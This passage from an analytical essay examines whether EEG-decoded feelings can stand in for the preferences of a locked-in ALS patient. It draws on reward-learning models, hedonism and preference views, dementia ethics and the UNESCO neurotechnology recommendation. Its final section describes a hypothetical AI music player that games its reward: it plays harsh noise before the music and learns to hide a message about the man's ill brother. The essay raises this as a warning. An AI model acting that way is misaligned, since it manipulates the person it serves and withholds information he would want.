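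Jeon and colleagues consider a person who rewards or punishes a robot. A simple system would treat each reward as +1 and each punishment as −1. But people judge a robot against what they expected of it, so they interpret a punishment as evidence that the robot did worse than expected. A music player that allowed for expectation in the same way would not drop the man's favourite track just because his EEG response weakened once he expected to hear it.

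Jeon and colleagues' model covers choices, including implicit ones such as turning a robot off. An EEG response isn't a choice, so the player would need a model of how the signal depends on enjoyment, arousal and wakefulness. Suppose that such a model gives these probabilities:

| What the man prefers | Decoder picks rock | Decoder picks piano |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 75% | 25% |
| Piano | 60% | 40% |

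The decoder is biased toward rock because rock is arousing. If it picks rock in 60 of 100 trials, a majority vote favours rock, but the observation model favours the piano, because the decoder is expected to pick rock 60 times for a man who prefers the piano. The model can therefore get the right answer despite the decoder's bias, and more trials make this more likely.

This works only if the probabilities are right for this man, and estimates from volunteers may not be. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. The player should therefore allow for uncertainty in both the table and his preference, which will make it learn more slowly.

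An observation model also lets the player identify labels to ignore. Suppose the decoder is 80% accurate in half the trials, when the man is alert, and 52% accurate in the other half, when he is drowsy. Its overall accuracy is 66%, and each trial provides 0.08 bits if the player treats them all alike. If the player can tell the alert trials from the drowsy ones, the average rises to 0.14 bits, nearly all of it from the alert trials. The player could therefore discard the drowsy half of the labels and still learn nearly twice as much in a day, provided that it can recognise drowsiness reliably.

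If the man can use an active interface, the player can also select when to present a question. Jeon and colleagues suggest picking the type of feedback with the highest expected information, after allowing for the burden of giving it. Suppose a question takes two minutes. With an 80% accurate interface, it gives 0.14 bits a minute, compared with 0.08 from one-minute passive labels that are 66% accurate. With a 60% accurate interface, it gives only 0.015, so passive labels would be the better use of his time. It also makes sense to save questions for cases where his preference is uncertain. If the probability that he prefers one of two tracks is already 95%, a 66% accurate label gives only about a fifth as much information as it would if he were equally likely to prefer either.

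In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations of good behaviour were most useful at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. The man's old playlists could serve as the demonstrations and give the player a reasonable starting point. The player could then use EEG or questions to settle choices that the playlists leave open.

Evidence from several sources can be combined by multiplying the probabilities, as long as the sources make their mistakes independently. If a displaced electrode causes the decoder to pick rock ten times in one afternoon, a player that treats the labels as independent will calculate odds of about 760 to 1 in favour of rock. Two decoders that use the same recording can also share a fault.

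EEG could also reduce the number of ratings the man has to give. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) studies how to find the best of several options when each true observation comes with a related score that is easier to obtain. Suppose the man rates each track several times and his ratings vary with his mood. The player can remove some of this variation by subtracting from each rating a multiple of the difference between his EEG score and its usual level for that track. If the variations in his ratings and EEG scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter, and he needs to give about a quarter fewer ratings. The player needs the usual EEG level for each track, but it can estimate this from recordings made without asking him anything. The method uses only differences from that level, so it works even if the decoder always scores rock too high.

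## Is a momentary feeling a preference?

Suppose a decoder could report without error, second by second, how pleasant or unpleasant the man found whatever was happening to him. Several times a day, a nurse pushes a thin tube into his airway to clear it. He hates this, and the decoder correctly reports strong displeasure each time. But he also wants the nurse to use the tube, because he would otherwise struggle to breathe. A system that used the decoded feeling as a preference label would record that he rejects a treatment he would ask for if he could speak.

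### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separate two parts of reward that people usually treat as one. "Liking" is the pleasure a reward gives, and "wanting" is the pull of a reward or of a cue for it. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the brain circuit for liking as small and fragile and the dopamine system for wanting as large and robust, which may be one reason intense desires are more common than intense pleasures. The two normally rise and fall together, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes, but in addiction someone can crave a drug long after it has stopped giving pleasure.

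Music might separate pleasure from craving on a smaller scale. The opening riff of a song the man has heard too often could make him crave the rest, although he no longer enjoys it. A decoder of pleasure and a decoder of craving would then give the song opposite labels.

He doesn't enjoy the tube or crave it. He wants it in the ordinary sense, as a means to something else. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* points out that Berridge and Robinson use quotation marks to distinguish these two senses of wanting. "Wanting" in quotation marks means craving, while wanting without them means a desire with a goal the person could state. A preference label should capture desires with goals, but even a perfect reading of pleasure and craving could miss them.

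*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Edmund Rolls's theory, which divides reward less sharply. In this theory, the same goal explains both why an animal works for a reward and how it feels when it gets one. If Rolls is right, pleasure should be a better guide to what people seek than the sharper division implies. The man's reward for putting up with the tube is easier breathing, so a decoder might detect his relief a minute later. But the system would still have to link that relief to the tube.

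### Experience and choice

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) draws a related distinction in economics between "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and "experienced utility", how good or bad it feels. In the paper's thought experiment, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Anyone who wanted to help him would go by the gasp rather than his indifference. A decoder could provide the same kind of evidence as the gasp for a patient who has lost both memory and movement.

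Healthy memory can mislead people too. Kahneman and colleagues call the feeling at one moment "instant utility", and think researchers can derive it from immediate reports or from physiological measurements. Adding it up over an episode of length T gives the episode's total utility:

$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

People remember an episode differently from how it felt at the time. In a Toronto hospital, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Their later ratings of the whole procedure followed the average of their ratings at the worst moment and at the end (a correlation of 0.67). The procedure's length made almost no difference (0.03), although it varied widely around an average of 23 minutes.

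Suppose a procedure causes discomfort of 4 in each of the first nine minutes and 8 in the tenth. The total is 44, and the average of the worst and last minutes is 8. Two extra minutes at 2 raise the total to 48 but lower that average to 5, so if memory follows the average, the patient should remember the longer procedure as less unpleasant. Doctors tested this on 682 patients. They left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half, which was uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than the minutes before. The patients given the extra minute rated the procedure better afterwards.

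If someone asks the man after each track whether he would like to hear it again, his answer may therefore depend mostly on its best moment and its ending, whereas the decoder could measure his enjoyment throughout. This is the best reason to think a perfect decoder might sometimes improve on asking, but it applies only if enjoyment is the aim. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to situations where a separate value judgment has made experience the relevant standard. That judgment seems reasonable for background music but much less so for the tube.

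### Wishes that a reaction can't express

A reaction is always to something that is happening now, and many of the man's wishes concern something else.

| What the man might want | What a perfect decoder would report |
|---|---|
| Rock in the afternoon, but silence when his daughter visits | He is enjoying the rock track |
| An audiobook, which nobody has thought of playing | He finds the piano mildly pleasant |
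| To keep listening to a difficult symphony until he understands it | He is bored |
| To wear headphones at night so that his wife can sleep | The headphones are uncomfortable |
| To have nobody record his feelings today | He is annoyed while the piano is playing |

More recordings would help with some of these. A system could play rock during the daughter's visits and find that he enjoys it less. But somebody has to think of each condition and option before the system can test it. More recordings also wouldn't show that the annoyance in the last row was about the recording itself.

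An ordinary choice between two tracks can't express a condition or a plan either, but the person takes these into account when choosing. If the man could choose between headphones and a loudspeaker, he would pick the headphones, and the label would be correct even though it contained nothing about his wife.

Refusal is especially hard to infer from feelings. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) describes a patient who turns down treatment because other people need it more, and a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds. Neither has to find the treatment unpleasant. Agreement is also hard to infer, because people can agree with things that are painful to hear. The decoders in the chatbot experiment could detect that a moral word had registered, but not whether the reader agreed with the statement, and even a perfect measure of pleasure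 wouldn't have shown that.

### The case for going by feelings

A hedonist would say that the tube example proves very little. Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of pain. The tube causes a minute of distress but prevents hours of breathlessness, so the man's experience is better overall with it. On this view, the system's mistake was to judge the treatment by one minute. A perfect decoder would measure exactly what matters, and the man's preferences would matter only as evidence about his experience. The colonoscopy studies suggest that preferences are imperfect evidence of this.

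Hedonism is most persuasive as a guide to caring for people who have no other way to communicate. Covertly aware patients, who show awareness only in their brain activity, may be in pain from pressure ulcers, muscle spasms or even being washed and dressed. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* adds that expecting pain can make it worse. A perfect decoder would be most valuable where nobody can see any sign of pain. When patients can wince, an observer can often see how much something hurts. During the colonoscopies, one observer's minute-by-minute estimates predicted some patients' later ratings with a correlation of 0.71.

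*Can they Feel?* argues that pleasure and pain are the natural starting point for these patients' welfare, and that carers should act as if a patient can feel them once there is some evidence for it. Ignoring real pain could do considerable harm, while wrongly assuming that someone feels pain does little harm. This argument is strong for a softer mattress or a favourite song, but weaker for heavy sedation, which could relieve pain while also taking away the few hours a day when a patient can follow his wife's voice.

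Hedonism and preference views can also disagree about sedation. On preference views, a life goes well when people get what they want, whether or not it feels good. A hedonist can weigh the pleasure of the wife's company against the pain, but if the pain is greater, hedonism favours sedation even for a patient who would choose to stay awake, while a preference view favours leaving him awake. Even if the decoder measured both feelings perfectly, it would not settle which view is right.

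The French survey of locked-in people suggests that such conflicts may be common, since only about half of those who called themselves happy wanted doctors to resuscitate them. Some may have expected resuscitation to leave them in a worse state, which a hedonist could accept as a good reason to refuse it. Even so, anyone who correctly measured their happiness and inferred that they wanted resuscitation would often have been wrong.

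### Past values and present pleasures

Philosophers have argued about a similar conflict in dementia. A woman who prizes her intellect writes, while healthy, that she doesn't want doctors to prolong her life if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Years later, she no longer cares about this and enjoys gardening and music. Her doctors must decide whether to follow the document or her present enjoyment.

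The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin favoured following the advance directive. He distinguished experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, in achieving what one considers important in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his view that critical interests can outlast a person's awareness of them. For example, if a sailor loved a wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after his death.

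Dworkin also argued from autonomy, the right to make decisions about one's own life. One explanation of this right is that people usually know best what is good for them. That explanation would give the woman's document little authority, because people judge poorly what they would want in circumstances they have never faced. Dworkin thought it inadequate, because autonomy also covers decisions that people know are bad for them, such as smoking. In his view, the right exists so that people can shape their lives by their own values, as the woman did when she wrote the document.

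Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepted many of Dworkin's ideas but denied that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Jaworska's encyclopedia entry separates the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to organise a family visit but still believe that family matters. Jaworska argues that these present values should guide that person's care, and that others should help the person act on them.

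A perfect emotion decoder wouldn't settle the woman's case for either philosopher. It would confirm that she enjoys the music, but Dworkin would call this an experiential interest, outweighed by her earlier critical interests. Jaworska would need evidence that the woman values something, and enjoyment is only a clue to that. If her pleasure rises when her daughter walks in, she may value the relationship or simply like the company. Worrying about her daughter would be better evidence of valuing her, but a decoder that reads only pleasure and displeasure could detect the worry but not what it was about.

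According to *The problem of value change*, Jongsma and colleagues distinguish passing wishes from preferences, which rest on values that people develop over time. They would probably class a reaction to a song as a wish at most. The paper responds that valuing may not require so much reflection, and cites Jaworska's account as an alternative.

Rebecca Dresser would give the decoder the most weight. She argues that a decision can affect only the present and future, so serving interests the patient no longer has is pointless. Seana Shiffrin also defends the patient's present wishes, but her reason is that people should be able to control their experiences by making choices. An involuntary brain response isn't a choice, so Shiffrin's argument gives the decoder much less support.

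The man with the two tracks is in a different position from the woman. If ALS has left his judgement intact, he still has values and can reason from them, and lacks only a way to tell anyone. Both Dworkin and Jaworska would then want him to decide for himself now. His enjoyment of a track is one thing he would consider.

Graham (2020) discusses the harder case of covertly aware patients in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*. Following instructions in a brain scanner takes attention, memory and an understanding of language. One patient answered questions using a scanner, indicating that he enjoyed watching hockey and was not in pain. Graham argues that such patients may still have a sense of what matters in their lives, and that it may have changed since the injury. An old document or a relative's reconstruction of what the patient would have wanted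 is then an unreliable guide.

Graham concludes that people making decisions for these patients should give more weight to how the patients are likely to experience their lives now. A perfect decoder would be very useful for this. Graham's evidence includes accounts by locked-in people, who often describe everyday frustrations and pleasures. But Tony Nicklinson, who asked an English court for the right to die after more than six years in the locked-in state, described it as "dull, miserable, demeaning, undignified, and intolerable". A decoder could have detected his misery, but his case also rested on his judgements that his life was "demeaning" and "undignified".

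Most laws on these decisions put a written directive first, then a reconstruction of what the patient would have chosen, and the patient's best interests last. Decoded feelings fit most naturally under best interests, so they would matter most for people who have never been able to make such decisions or who left no evidence of their wishes.

### Consent to an involuntary signal

Someone who answers through an active interface can keep a thought private by not answering, but they can't stop their brain from reacting to music, a boring visitor or a carer they dislike. The errors of current decoders give them some privacy, which a perfect decoder would take away.

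In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. According to a summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions, its proposed policies include requiring an explicit opt-in or a legal basis before anyone collects, processes or shares neural data, except in life-threatening emergencies. The Recommendation also covers data such as eye movements and heart rate when someone could use them to infer a mental state, so it would still apply if a wristband replaced the EEG cap.

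The Recommendation opposes pressuring anyone to use neurotechnology, especially vulnerable groups such as people with disabilities. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the Recommendation also says people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology or be subject to it, and that their consent must be free and informed.

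The words "at any time" are difficult because the man has no way to withdraw once he can't answer. While he still can, he can agree to the recordings and set limits on which feelings the system decodes, who sees the results and how long anyone keeps them. But Dworkin argues that a competent person's new decision overrides even a formal earlier one. If a Jehovah's Witness has signed a refusal of transfusions but pleads for one when she needs it, doctors should give it. If the man changed his mind too, nobody would know.

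Decoded displeasure during a session can't count as withdrawing consent, since it might be about the recording or about his shoulder. A guardian could decide for him, which the reference to a "legal basis" seems to allow, but relatives often predict such wishes wrongly. A sensible precaution would be to let his original consent expire after a few months. Recording would then stop unless he could renew his consent himself or an independent person found good reason to continue.

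People with ALS may be open to discussing passive recording while they can still refuse it. For *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication*, Branco, Pels and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 locked-in people in the Netherlands, all of whom could still signal yes and no. The interviewees generally preferred to learn about brain-computer interfaces when they were approaching or entering the locked-in state.

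The interviews also covered how people would like to control an interface. Participants watched animations of eight methods, imagined using each one for about ten seconds, and ranked their favourites, assuming all of them worked perfectly. Attempting to speak or move ranked highest. Methods that rely on the brain's response to a flashing letter or a sound were among the least popular. The researchers conclude that locked-in people prefer active to reactive control.

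That conclusion may be slightly too broad, because counting backwards was also unpopular, though it is just as deliberate as attempting to move. The researchers also did not ask about passive emotion reading, which requires no decision from the user. Even the flashing letters require the user to decide which letter to attend to. People who dislike the flashing letters might dislike passive emotion reading even more, but they might also welcome the reduced effort.

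Participants ranked six possible uses, putting direct conversation first, and private conversation and writing second. Expressing emotions and making art were the bottom two. The ranking gives little evidence of demand for a device that shows other people how its user feels, though participants who could already answer questions had less need of one than the man does.

### When the system changes the feeling

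Even with the man's consent, a system can score well by changing his feelings in ways he wouldn't want. Suppose the player's reward is the rise in his pleasure from the lowest point of a session to the end. If it plays the piano when his pleasure is at 0 and raises it to 1, it earns 1 point. If it first plays a minute of harsh noise that lowers his pleasure to −3, and the piano then raises it to 1, it earns 4. A player that learned by trial and error would come to start each session with the noise. The decoder makes no mistakes in this example, so improving it wouldn't prevent this.

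Scoring the whole session would fix this fault. With one minute of noise and three of piano, his total pleasure is −3 + 3 = 0, compared with 4 for four minutes of piano. But a system can still serve him badly and get a good total. Suppose the same system also decides which messages to read aloud to him, and his brother, who is seriously ill, writes to tell him so. The message would make the man miserable for days, so a system that maximised his pleasure would learn to leave out messages like it. He would almost certainly want to hear the news, but the decoder would never detect the omission, because he can't be upset about a message he doesn't know exists.

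Dworkin's distinction explains why this is a harm: the man has a critical interest in his brother's life, regardless of how it affects his mood. A strict hedonist would have to find the harm elsewhere, such as in the brother's distress at getting no reply.

Under the UNESCO Recommendation, Inside Privacy reports, states should prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes and restrict its use for nudging. The national commissions' summary also lists closed-loop environments, which respond to a user's neural signals, among the applications that raise profound ethical questions. A player that chooses music based on EEG is both a recommender system and a closed loop. But the player learned to hide the brother's message without anyone designing it to, so a ban on manipulative purposes might not cover this behavior.
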